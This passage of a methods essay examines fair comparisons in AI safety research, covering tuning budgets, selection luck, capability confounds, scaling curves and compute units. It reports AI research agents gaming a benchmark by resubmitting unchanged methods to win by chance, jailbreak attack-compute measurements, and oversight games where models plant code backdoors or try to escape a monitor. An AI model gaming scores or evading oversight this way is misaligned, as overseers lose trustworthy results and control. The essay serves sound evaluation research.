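If a team compares a new technique for removing misbehaviour with fine-tuning at only the standard learning rate, and the fine-tuning fails, the technique may get credit for a result that a higher rate might also have achieved. A claim that some misbehaviour survives safety training has the same weakness if the training used only the standard rate. The researchers recommend that any such test include rates about ten times the standard one and check for damage to capabilities.

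### When the simple method wins

In *Selective Generalization* (July 2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways of training a model on a narrow task without making it behave worse elsewhere. In one setting, they trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice, which normally makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Each method could use about 300 examples of good behaviour to prevent this. The simplest methods added these examples to the training data or used a KL penalty to keep the model's behaviour on them close to the original model's. More elaborate methods constrained the model's internal representations or removed the parts of each weight update that conflicted with the good examples.

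The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs between learning the task and behaving well elsewhere. Adding the examples to the training mix slightly reduced good behaviour. The model had not generated these examples, so ordinary training on them also taught it their style. The KL penalty instead used the same examples to preserve how the model already behaved.

Azarbal and colleagues conclude that a simple KL penalty outperforms more sophisticated methods, but their second setting supports this less well. They trained a small Gemma model on mathematics problems in which the user was always right, and the model learned to agree with users even when they were wrong. The KL penalty did well, but gradient projection, a more sophisticated method, had the best position on the plot. The error bars were wide even with six seeds per method, so the ranking is uncertain. Gradient projection also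 had no obvious strength to vary and appeared as a single point, while the KL penalty appeared as a curve across many strengths, which gave it more chances to achieve a good trade-off.

### The expected best of n attempts

Researchers usually try several configurations and report the best. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting how good the best result would be, on average, after each number of attempts. The best of $n$ scores is at most $v$ only if all $n$ scores are at most $v$. If the attempts are independent random draws, this gives

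$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\Big[\hat P(V\le v)^n - \hat P(V<v)^n\Big]$$

where $\hat P(V\le v)$ is the share of completed runs that scored $v$ or less. Nobody has to train anything extra, because the runs already exist.

For example, suppose a team trains each of two methods with five random configurations. Method A gets safety scores of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74. Method B gets 40, 55, 68, 75 and 80. For $n = 2$, the chance that 80 is the best of two draws from B's scores is $1^2 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. Repeating this for every score gives the expected bests:

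| Attempts | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.0 | 63.6 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 71.6 |
| 3 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| 5 | 73.6 | 77.7 |

A plot of this has the number of attempts on the horizontal axis, the expected best validation score on the vertical axis, and one curve per method. Here the curves cross between two and three attempts, so A is the better choice for a team that can do only two training runs, and B is better for a team that can do three or more.

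*Show Your Work* found such a crossing in a real task, classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, did better than a neural network when each had fewer than about ten tuning attempts, and the network did better with more. The network also used more compute per attempt, because one training run took 39 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 1.6 seconds on an ordinary processor for logistic regression. Multiplying the number of attempts by each method's average training time puts the curves on a common scale of hours. Most papers at the time did not report enough information to draw either plot. In a sample of fifty papers from a leading language-processing conference in 2018, only 10% reported the number of tuning attempts.

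The formula tends to underestimate the expected best score when $n$ is large. With five runs and $n = 5$, it gives method B 77.7, although the best of the five runs scored 80, because it allows the same run to be drawn more than once. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimate is biased and derived an unbiased one. But *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) compared three estimators and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better. Reporting either kind of estimate is better than reporting only the maximum.

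### How much luck selection adds

In the example above, some configurations really are better than others. Selection also raises the score when all the attempts are equally good. If every method has true score $\mu$ and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best measured score is on average

$$\mu + \sigma\, m_n, \qquad m_n=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

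where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. With an error of 3 points, which is about what a test of 200 questions gives for a model that gets 80% right, the results are:

| Equally good methods tried | $m_n$ | Best score above the true one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.6 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 6.1 |
| 150 | 2.65 | 7.9 |

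A team that tries 150 worthless variations on a baseline should therefore expect the best one to appear about 8 points better. The inflation is smaller if all the methods are tested on the same questions, because a lucky set of questions then helps them all. If the methods really differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$, the real share averages $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, which is half for $\tau = 3$ and 92% for $\tau = 10$.

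### AI researchers with 150 attempts

Automated research makes this problem much larger, because AI agents can try hundreds of methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describes teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents that developed training methods against ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Each team worked on one problem for up to 48 hours. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained a small open model with it, saw the scores and tried again.

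A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve one of them scored zero. Several rules limited the other ways to raise a score:

| Rule | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 minutes of training on one H200 GPU | Training compute per method | Compute spent on the whole search |
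| No training data from the agents or any larger model | Distillation from a stronger model | |
| No benchmark data in training | Learning the test questions | Learning from about 150 rounds of scores |
| Checks on general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions | Safety bought with lost ability | Drops of up to roughly 11 to 13 points |
| A hidden benchmark | Overfitting to the visible ones | |

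The capability check is weaker than it sounds, because all ten winning methods passed it even though their instruction-following scores fell, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of the problems. The hidden benchmark is stronger evidence, because the method with the highest visible score also beat the untrained model on it for all ten problems.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who spent up to eight hours on each of 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. On jailbreaks, the best AI method closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. On sycophancy, they closed 26% and 12%. Chen and colleagues warn against reading this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the AI figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements, which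 biases it upwards.

By the arithmetic above, with errors of 3 points, the best of 150 equally good methods gains 7.9 points from luck. The people submitted between one and seven ideas per problem, and the team trained each one with three seeds. If averaging over seeds reduces the error as much as possible, the best of seven gains about 2.3 points. That bias would then give the agents an advantage of between 5 and 6 points, which is far too small to explain the gap on jailbreaks but could be a substantial part of the 14-point gap on sycophancy.

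The real error may be larger than 3 points, because a geometric mean is very sensitive to its lowest component. A method that closes 60%, 60% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 15%. If luck raises the last figure to 4%, the score becomes 24%.

Feedback and repeated attempts probably explain more of the gap than luck does. On the four problems where at least one human idea passed the capability check and scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. The agent teams on those problems tried at least three methods an hour, so they had probably made 25 or more attempts by then. With only as many attempts as the people had, the agents would probably have been behind on all four. On the other three problems, no human idea scored above zero under the rules, so the agents needed only one valid improvement to win.

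Equal spending would favour the agents. Five agents at $4 an hour each cost $960 for 48 hours, excluding GPUs, while seven human ideas at $150 an hour could cost up to $8,400. The study is good evidence that a cheap automated search finds useful methods, but it does not show that a typical AI idea is better than a typical human one.

### Equal budgets, fresh tests and several seeds

The most direct remedy, as with steering and written prompts, is to give the baseline the same search budget as the new method. The search should cover a range of learning rates wide enough to include unusual ones. Where equal budgets are impossible, *Show Your Work* points out that a comparison is still informative if the method with the smaller budget wins, because more tuning for it would not change the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the budget could be the reason. Even equal numbers of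 trials are not perfectly fair, because people already know good ranges of settings for popular methods.

After choosing a winner, researchers should test it on data that played no part in the choice. In the example with 150 equally good methods, the winner's expected score on a fresh test falls back to the true average, losing the 8 points that came from luck. The fresh test works only once, because a team that runs five finalists on it and reports the best is selecting again and can expect luck to add about 3.5 points to the reported score.

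Chen and colleagues followed this rule for one of their tests. They used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then evaluated the choice with Petri, an automated audit in which another model invents scenarios and scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (lower is safer). For two problems they also audited methods from further down the ranking:

| Method's rank on the visible benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
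|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The winners are clearly safer than the untrained models, so the gains are not just luck. But on deception the winner did no better than a method from the middle of the ranking, and on prompt injection it was only slightly ahead. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks, the small models or the short training runs may limit further progress, or that returns are diminishing, but picking winners on random differences in scores would produce the same pattern.

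A fresh test should also be a different kind of test from the one used for selection. In another experiment, three teams of agents each optimised against a single jailbreak benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on that benchmark for the three teams. On three refusal benchmarks that a team had not used, its winning method changed the average score by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing on new questions from the same jailbreak benchmark would probably not have revealed this failure.

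Averaging each method's score over several random seeds reduces the effect of luck. With five seeds, an independent error of 3 points falls to 1.3, and the expected inflation in the best score among 150 methods falls from 7.9 points to about 3.6, but this takes 750 training runs. A design that takes only 200 runs trains all 150 methods once, reruns the top ten with five new seeds each, and chooses among them using only the new scores. If the ten are equally good, the winner's score is still inflated by about 2 points on average. A final fresh test of the winner removes this inflation. Extra seeds cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of test questions, since every run uses the same ones.

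Agents have also learned to exploit the noise. The monitor caught 39 cases of cheating among the study's 1,601 methods, and in 26 of these the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by luck. With an error of 3 points, the best of five submissions of the same model would score 3.5 points higher on average than a single submission.

When the method under test is a search, researchers have to repeat the whole search. In experiments on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues removed parts of the agents' setup one at a time. The best score after 150 methods was 23.3% with the full setup, 17.1% when agents could not see one another's results, and 29.4% when they lost internet access but kept a stored literature review. Each figure comes from one search, and repeated searches under the same conditions differed by more than these gaps, so the apparent 6-point gain from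 removing internet access may be due to chance.

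## Stronger base models and comparison along scaling curves

Comparing a new safety method with a well-tuned baseline is still unfair if the baseline runs on a weaker base model. If a team builds its method on this year's model and compares the result with a score published last year, the method also gets credit for a year of progress in base models. If the team tests only one model size or compute budget, the result can also depend on that choice.

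### Which safety scores rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely common safety tests follow general capability. They first gave each model a capability score:

1. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.
2. They rescaled each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more because of its units.
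3. They computed the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the 12 results that varies most between models. A model's value on it is its capability score.

This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results. It was 4.58 for Llama 3 70B Instruct, 1.10 for Llama 3 8B Instruct, −1.86 for Llama 2 7B Chat and −7.56 for Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat.

The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety test, where a higher score means a safer model. They computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one reverses the other.

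| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts (used in oversight research) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives chat answers that a model judge rates highly | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows few stereotypes | 28.5% |
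| HarmBench, GCG attacks | Resists automatically optimised jailbreaks | −28.4% |
| HarmBench, human jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks that people wrote | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and around half of the safety tests correlated about as strongly with capability. With only 26 models, a correlation between roughly −39% and 39% could be due to chance, so the two HarmBench results are consistent with no trend. Rank correlations also don't show how many points a score changes. MACHIAVELLI scores, for instance, barely differed between models.

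Suppose a team fine-tunes Llama 3 8B to be more truthful and beats an older method tested on Llama 2 7B. The new system would probably do better on TruthfulQA even if the new method did nothing. The best control is to run the older method on Llama 3 8B as well. If that is impossible, the team can plot TruthfulQA scores against capability for many models and measure how far the new system scores above the trend. For example, suppose the new system scores 53%, which is 12 points above the older one. If models as capable as Llama 3 8B average 50%, the method's effect is probably closer to 3 points than to 12.

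On tests where scores fall as capability rises, a stronger base model can hide a real gain. For example, a method that reduces sycophancy might look useless if researchers apply it to a more capable model than the baseline's, and the extra capability makes that model more sycophantic to begin with.

A test that tracks capability can still help compare methods on the same model. Khan and colleagues' debate experiments used QuALITY, but the debaters and the judge stayed the same between conditions, so a better model can't explain debate's lead. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed works in principle but think it is a weak norm, because later papers tend to drop it once a test becomes popular. They prefer tests designed to remove the influence of capability on scores.

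Their example is calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure, can be split into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[a_c(1-a_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here $c$ is the stated confidence and $a_c$ is the model's accuracy on answers given with that confidence. Suppose one model is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09 (lower is better). The second model looks better calibrated by Brier score only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

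### Does the cause matter if the model is safer?

A model that states fewer falsehoods misleads fewer people, whether the improvement came from a safety method or from a better base model. A developer choosing a model to answer factual questions therefore has good reason to care about the package gain.

Ren and colleagues reply that capability doesn't improve every safety property. The models that did best on TruthfulQA also tended to know more about biological weapons, so overall risk may not have fallen. They add that if scaling will fix a problem anyway, safety researchers should work on problems that scaling doesn't affect or makes worse. This second argument is about research priorities and doesn't make the truthfulness gain any less real.

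*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, January 2026) strengthens the first argument. The review examined 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between levels of harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity, and greater capability can lower the probability while raising the severity. Suppose an old model gives harmful answers to 10% of dangerous requests, and each answer does 1 unit of harm because the instructions rarely work. A new model gives harmful answers to only 5%, but its instructions work, so each answer does 4 units of harm. The expected harm per dangerous request has doubled from 0.10 to 0.20, even though the failure rate has halved.

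Yu and colleagues also found that 81% of the benchmarks test only risks their designers specified in advance. A more capable model may fail in ways that nobody wrote a test for, so its higher scores on existing tests are weak evidence about its total risk.

### Vertical and horizontal gaps

A single comparison can mislead even when both methods use the same base model and compute. Suppose method A's attack success rate is $0.5\,C^{-0.1}$ after $C$ units of training compute, and method B's is $0.6\,C^{-0.2}$. The two rates are equal when $C^{0.1} = 1.2$, or $C \approx 6.2$.

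| Compute | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 6.2 | 42% | 42% |
| 100 | 32% | 24% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 10% |

A team that tests methods A and B with 1 unit of compute finds A ahead by 10 points, and a team that tests them with 100 units finds B ahead by 8. Both comparisons are compute-matched and correct. To see where the ranking reverses, researchers need a scaling curve for each method, which plots its score against increasing amounts of a resource such as compute.

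Researchers can measure the distance between the curves in two ways. The vertical gap is the difference in score at equal compute, which is 8 points at 100 units. The horizontal gap is the difference in the compute needed for an equal score. B reaches A's 32% with 25 units, a quarter of the compute, but A would need about 1,600 units, 16 times the compute, to reach B's 24%. When the slopes differ, the horizontal gap depends on the target score, so a claim like "four times more efficient" means little unless the researchers state the target.

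The vertical gap is more informative for a developer with a fixed budget who wants to know how many attacks will succeed. The horizontal gap is better for estimating savings. It also helps when a point on the test has no clear meaning, because it stays the same under any rescaling of the scores that preserves their order. Bhatnagar's exchange rate for samples and the compute that SAFFRON-1 saves over best-of-N at equal attack success are both horizontal gaps.

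Horizontal gaps are unreliable where curves are flat. At 100 units, lowering A's attack success by one point takes 38% more compute, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in the gap. If one method levels off before it reaches the target, the horizontal gap is infinite.

### Image classifiers and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured both gaps for adversarial training on CIFAR-10. In 238 training runs, they varied the size of the network, the number of synthetic training images and the quality of those images. For images of perfect quality, they estimated the loss on attacked test images as

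$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of images. Training compute is proportional to $N \times D$. If developers split it between the two in the best way, the part of the loss above 0.48 falls in proportion to $C^{-0.117}$, where the exponent is $0.24 \times 0.23/(0.24+0.23)$. Doubling the compute therefore removes about 8% of that part, and halving it takes roughly 370 times the compute.

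The fits suggested that the previous record holder had used too large a network and too few images. A network less than a third of the size, trained on more images with the same total compute, classified 71.6% of images correctly under AutoAttack, compared with 70.7% for the old record. The researchers also matched the old record with 20% less training compute. This horizontal gap is easier to appreciate than the vertical gap, which is only 90 of 10,000 test images. They used essentially the same training method as the record holder, so the gain came from dividing the compute differently. With a larger compute budget, they reached 73.7%.

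They also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%. A line fitted to their results converts loss to accuracy as $1.2575 - 0.7496L$, which gives 90% at the loss floor of $L = 0.48$. To find out why, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best network. Human accuracy averaged 90.5%, assuming people would get all the other images right. Some attacks had changed what the picture appeared to show, and the researchers judged 727 of the images to be invalid. So part of the gap to 100% comes from flaws in the test that no training method could fix.

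The agreement between the two figures supports the predicted ceiling, but the long-range forecasts vary a lot with the formula. For one of their image sets, the researchers' three formulas predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, about 7,000 times the compute of their largest run. By the same conversion, these losses correspond to accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. Their estimate that matching people would take $10^{30}$ FLOPs extrapolates to roughly 700 million times the compute of the largest run. Researchers still considered the problem unsolved in March 2026, judging by the title of *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which cites the study.

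### Attack compute against defence compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) varied both the attacker's and the defender's compute budgets. They turned language models into classifiers that, for example, label an email as spam or not. The models came from the Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion) families. The attacks added a few tokens to the text. An attack counted as a success only if the model had classified the original text correctly, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes did not make it look less robust.

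Without safety training, larger models were not reliably safer. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. A team that tested only two sizes could have reported either trend.

More attack compute raised success much more predictably. With success rate $\rho$ and attack compute $\kappa$, Howe and colleagues fitted

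$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which can take any value, so the formula never predicts a rate below 0 or above 1. If $a = 0.5$, four times the compute doubles the odds. That moves a 1% success rate to 2%, a 50% rate to 67% and a 98% rate to 99%. The same improvement in the attack therefore appears as a gain of 1 or 17 percentage points, depending on the starting rate.

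The researchers then trained the models on attacked examples, adding 200 new ones each round. After five rounds, attack success on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones to become equally robust, but more FLOPs, so which size looks better depends on whether the horizontal axis shows examples or compute.

The researchers plotted the attack compute needed for 2% success against the compute used for defence, on logarithmic axes. A slope of 1 would mean that doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double theirs too. Every model size had a slope below 1. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defence compute would raise the attack compute needed by only 41%. The slopes were even worse for the defender when the attacker put the added tokens in a different position in the text from the one used in training.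 But larger models' curves lay further towards the region where attacks need more compute, so the researchers think defence could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues. The slope describes how the attack compute needed grows with defence compute, not which side uses more in total, since the defender trains a model once while the attacker needs compute for each text.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, later used a horizontal measure for jailbreaks of chat models. They recorded the average compute spent per request by the time an attack had succeeded on half of the requests in HarmBench:

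| Attack | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimises added tokens) | 20.0 TFLOP | 173.7 | 399.7 |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the prompt) | 15.5 TFLOP | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| JailBroken (tries ready-made templates) | 8.2 TFLOP | 13.4 | 22.8 |

GCG needs 20 times as much compute to break the 7B model as the 0.5B model. Most of that increase comes from the extra compute per step, because GCG runs the target model many times at each step and the 7B model has 14 times as many parameters. Only a factor of about 1.4 is left for greater resistance. The extra compute per step barely hinders an attacker who has enough compute. The two attacks that use less compute still succeeded on at least 94% of requests to the 7B model within ten tries.

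Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tülu 3 8B after each training stage. GCG and PAIR never reached a 50% success rate against the model with supervised training alone, so its horizontal measure is infinite for both attacks. After DPO, GCG reached 50% with 521 TFLOP and PAIR with 80 TFLOP. The supervised model was also the safest in Lambert and colleagues' own tests.

### Oversight as the gap widens

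Studies of supervision can scale the difference in capability between the supervising model and the model it supervises. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models play four games in which one side supervises and the other tries to get past it. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Debate, a judge has to pick the right side. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for sabotage in a program. Wargames is a role-play in which a monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping.

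The researchers converted the win rates into Elo ratings, as in chess, with separate ratings for supervising and evading. A supervisor rated $E_G$ beats an evader rated $E_H$ with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

so a supervisor 400 points behind wins 1 game in 11. They then fitted each rating against the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena.

| Game | Evader's rating as models improve | Supervisor's rating as models improve | Predicted oversight success at a 400-point general gap |
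|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Nearly flat | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

The figures in the last column apply if developers can bridge the gap in steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, and every step has to succeed. The figures are for the number of steps that gives the best chance of success.

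These predictions are fragile. The 14 models span only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so a 400-point gap is outside the range of the data. The researchers also assumed that the lines stay straight, although they had found that ratings level off in a simple counting game once models play perfectly. Debate's 51.7% is close to the 50% that a judge gets by guessing, and each debate dataset had only 20 questions.

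The slopes can also reflect programming skill rather than evasion, which is the base-model confound again. In Backdoor Code, more capable models wrote more working backdoors, but these were no harder to detect, so the steep slope comes mostly from better programming. The measure of capability is also debatable, since Ren and colleagues treated Chatbot Arena as an alignment benchmark and found that it had a 62.1% correlation with their capability score.

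In later experiments on judged debate, Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's lead over the judge in checking solutions mattered more than its lead in solving problems. This suggests that a general rating is the wrong horizontal axis for scaling curves.

### How far to trust a fitted curve

A curve fitted to a few points can look precise but predict poorly. Suppose a method's attack success is 50% at 1 unit of compute and 40% at 10, each measured on 400 separate prompts. A power law through the two points predicts 26% at 1,000 units. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval from 17% to 39%, and this assumes that the power law is right, which two points are too few to test. Ganguli and colleagues' three model sizes allow only a crude check of a curve's shape. Howe and colleagues had many more sizes, but their largest Pythia model got only 5 rounds of adversarial training, versus 60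 for the smallest, so the curves are shortest for the largest models, which matter most to the forecast.

Rates near 0 or 1 cause two problems. Below about 0.001 units of compute, the power law for method A predicts an attack success rate above 100%, so it can't hold there. Log-odds avoid this problem, but estimates based on rare events are still imprecise. Howe and colleagues evaluated models on about 500 examples, where a 2% success rate is only 10 successful attacks. The true rate could easily be 1% or 3.5%, so the attack compute needed to reach 2% is correspondingly uncertain.

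Tuning every point fairly takes a lot of compute. Suppose a team trains five models, each taking ten times the compute of the one before, and tries 20 settings at each size. This takes about 222,000 times the compute of one run of the smallest model, and 90% of it goes to the largest size. Tuning only the four smaller sizes and training the largest once, with guessed settings, cuts the total to about 32,000. But good settings change with scale. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a tuning study first and lowered the learning rate from 0.3 for their smaller datasets to 0.1 for their largest. Howe and colleagues used one learning-rate schedule to fine-tune classifiers that differed in size by more than a factor of 1,000, which might explain some of the uneven results between sizes. If one method tolerates untuned settings better than another, their curves can cross, or fail to cross, for reasons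 unrelated to how well the methods scale.

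## Choosing which quantity to hold equal

Researchers who plot a scaling curve have to choose its horizontal axis, and researchers who match two methods at a single budget have to choose what to count. The comparisons in the earlier sections made different choices:

| Study | Comparison | Held equal | Left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Best-of-16 and RLHF | Starting model, prompt, reward model | Training compute; answering compute (roughly 16 to 1) |
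| Qiu and colleagues | SAFFRON-1 and best-of-32 | Model, attacks, answering FLOPs including scorer calls | Compute to train the new scorer |
| Ferreira and colleagues | Debate and nine votes | Model, number of answers | Tokens (3.4 to 1), elapsed time (1.6 to 1) |
| Tran and Kiela | Debate and a single call | Model, allowance of thinking tokens | Thinking tokens actually used |
| Khan and colleagues | Judged debate and consultancy | Models, transcript length, samples per argument | How often the judge hears a defence of the right answer |
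| Wu, Arora and colleagues | Steering and a prompt | Model, concepts, test | Settings tried (14 strengths, one prompt) |
| Ivison and colleagues | DPO and PPO | Starting model, preference pairs | Training compute, newly generated answers |
| Lambert and colleagues | Tülu 3 with and without safety data | Base model, all other data | Length of the training run |
| Rice and colleagues | Basic adversarial training and TRADES | Stopping at the best moment | Weight decay |
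| Chen, Wen and Kirchner | AI agents and human researchers | Problems, benchmarks | Attempts, feedback between attempts |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | New and old records on CIFAR-10 | Total training compute | Network size, number of images |

None of these studies equalised money or the time a user waits. The quantities they didn't equalise can differ greatly between methods. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, nine votes roughly tied with debate on most tasks, but debate used enough tokens for about 30 votes.

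It makes sense to hold equal whatever is most likely to explain a gain other than the method itself. Multi-agent debate might help only because it generates more answers, so the methods being compared should use the same number of tokens or samples. When a stronger model writes the safety data, the gain might come from that model, so the same model should write the data for both methods.

Researchers should not hold equal something that the method works by changing. If they compared systems only at equal rates of refusing harmful requests, no method that teaches refusal could show a gain. KL divergence fails as a unit partly because it measures how much training changed a model rather than the resources training used.

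### FLOPs

For each token, a model with $N$ parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or $2N$ FLOPs. In training, working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again. Training on $D$ tokens and answering a request therefore take roughly

$$C_{\text{train}} \approx 6ND \qquad\qquad C_{\text{answer}} \approx 2N \times (\text{tokens read} + \text{tokens written})$$

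Both formulas leave out some extra computation needed for long texts. For models that use only part of their network for each token, $N$ should count only the parameters in use. A model that uses 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters per token needs a tenth of the computation the formulas would give if $N$ counted all of them.

Training FLOPs measure the computation used to train a model. They are misleading when a team counts pretraining together with its own fine-tuning. Pretraining an 8B model on 15 trillion tokens takes about $7\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, while fine-tuning it with three passes over 1,000 safety examples of 500 tokens each takes about $7\times10^{16}$, ten million times less. Two fine-tuning methods could therefore differ a hundredfold in compute and still have nearly the same total. Reinforcement learning has to be counted separately, because the model also generates its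 training answers and a reward model scores them.

Answering FLOPs measure the computation used to produce each reply, regardless of hardware or price. The count has to include every model involved, as Qiu and colleagues did by counting the safety scorer. Even a complete count often predicts speed badly because it ignores how many operations can run at the same time (*The Framework Tax*, 2023). For example, splitting a network's large matrices into smaller factors can remove 75% of the FLOPs and still make the network slower on a GPU, which handles one large multiplication better than several small ones (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, *The Efficiency Misnomer*, 2021).

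### Tokens, samples, money and time

Token counts measure how much text a model processes. If both methods use the same model, equal tokens mean roughly equal FLOPs. But a token from a 70B model takes almost nine times the computation of one from an 8B model. Developers also split text into tokens differently, so the same answer might be 400 tokens for one model and 500 for another.

Holding the number of samples equal is a good way to test whether a method beats asking the model again. But it favours methods that read or generate more tokens per sample, such as debate.

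Deployers usually care most about monetary cost, which also puts tokens, scorers, tools and human labour on one scale. But prices include a provider's margins and discounts, so a price cut can reverse the ranking of two methods even when neither has changed.

Elapsed time matters to anyone waiting for a reply. It can be reported as the sum of the call times or as the time the user waits, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi asks researchers to state which they use. If five calls of 4 seconds each run at once, the sum is 20 seconds but the user waits only 4. Throughput is the number of examples processed per second, which doesn't show how long each one takes. In Dehghani and colleagues' example, a system that processes a batch of 100 examples in one second has a throughput of 100 per second, but each example takes one second. All these measures depend on the chips, the software and the programmer's skill,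 so results from two laboratories are rarely comparable.

### Human labels and parameters

The number of human labels is the right unit when people's time is the scarce resource, as it often is in preference training. It is misleading when some labels take far more work than others. Choosing between two short answers might take a minute, whereas the people in Recchia and colleagues' second experiment spent about 20 minutes researching each question. Hours of work would be a better unit there. Holding the number of labels equal also doesn't limit compute, so one method may make many more passes over its labels than another.

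The number of parameters mainly shows whether a model fits in memory. Dehghani and colleagues consider it the most problematic unit for judging efficiency. They measured versions of an image classifier that cuts each picture into square patches and treats every patch as a token:

| Patch width | Parameters | Computation per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels | 86.5 million | 78.5 GFLOP | 7.17 ms |
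| 16 pixels | 86.6 million | 17.6 GFLOP | 1.30 ms |
| 32 pixels | 88.2 million | 4.4 GFLOP | 0.39 ms |
| 64 pixels | 95.3 million | 0.9 GFLOP | 0.11 ms |

(A GFLOP is a billion FLOPs.) The version with the fewest parameters uses 84 times as much computation as the version with the most. Comparing these models at equal parameter counts would therefore leave almost everything a user pays for uncontrolled.

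The choice of unit also reversed rankings in their experiments on network design. The Switch Transformer, which uses only a few of its many parameters for each token, did worse than an ordinary Transformer with the same number of parameters, but better at equal FLOPs or equal speed. The Universal Transformer, which reuses the same weights in every layer, looked efficient for its number of parameters but inefficient for its FLOPs. A network with 48 layers clearly beat a shallower, wider one of similar size and FLOPs, but it had no clear advantage when compared by speed, because a wide network can do more of its work in parallel.

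### One pair of methods with two winners

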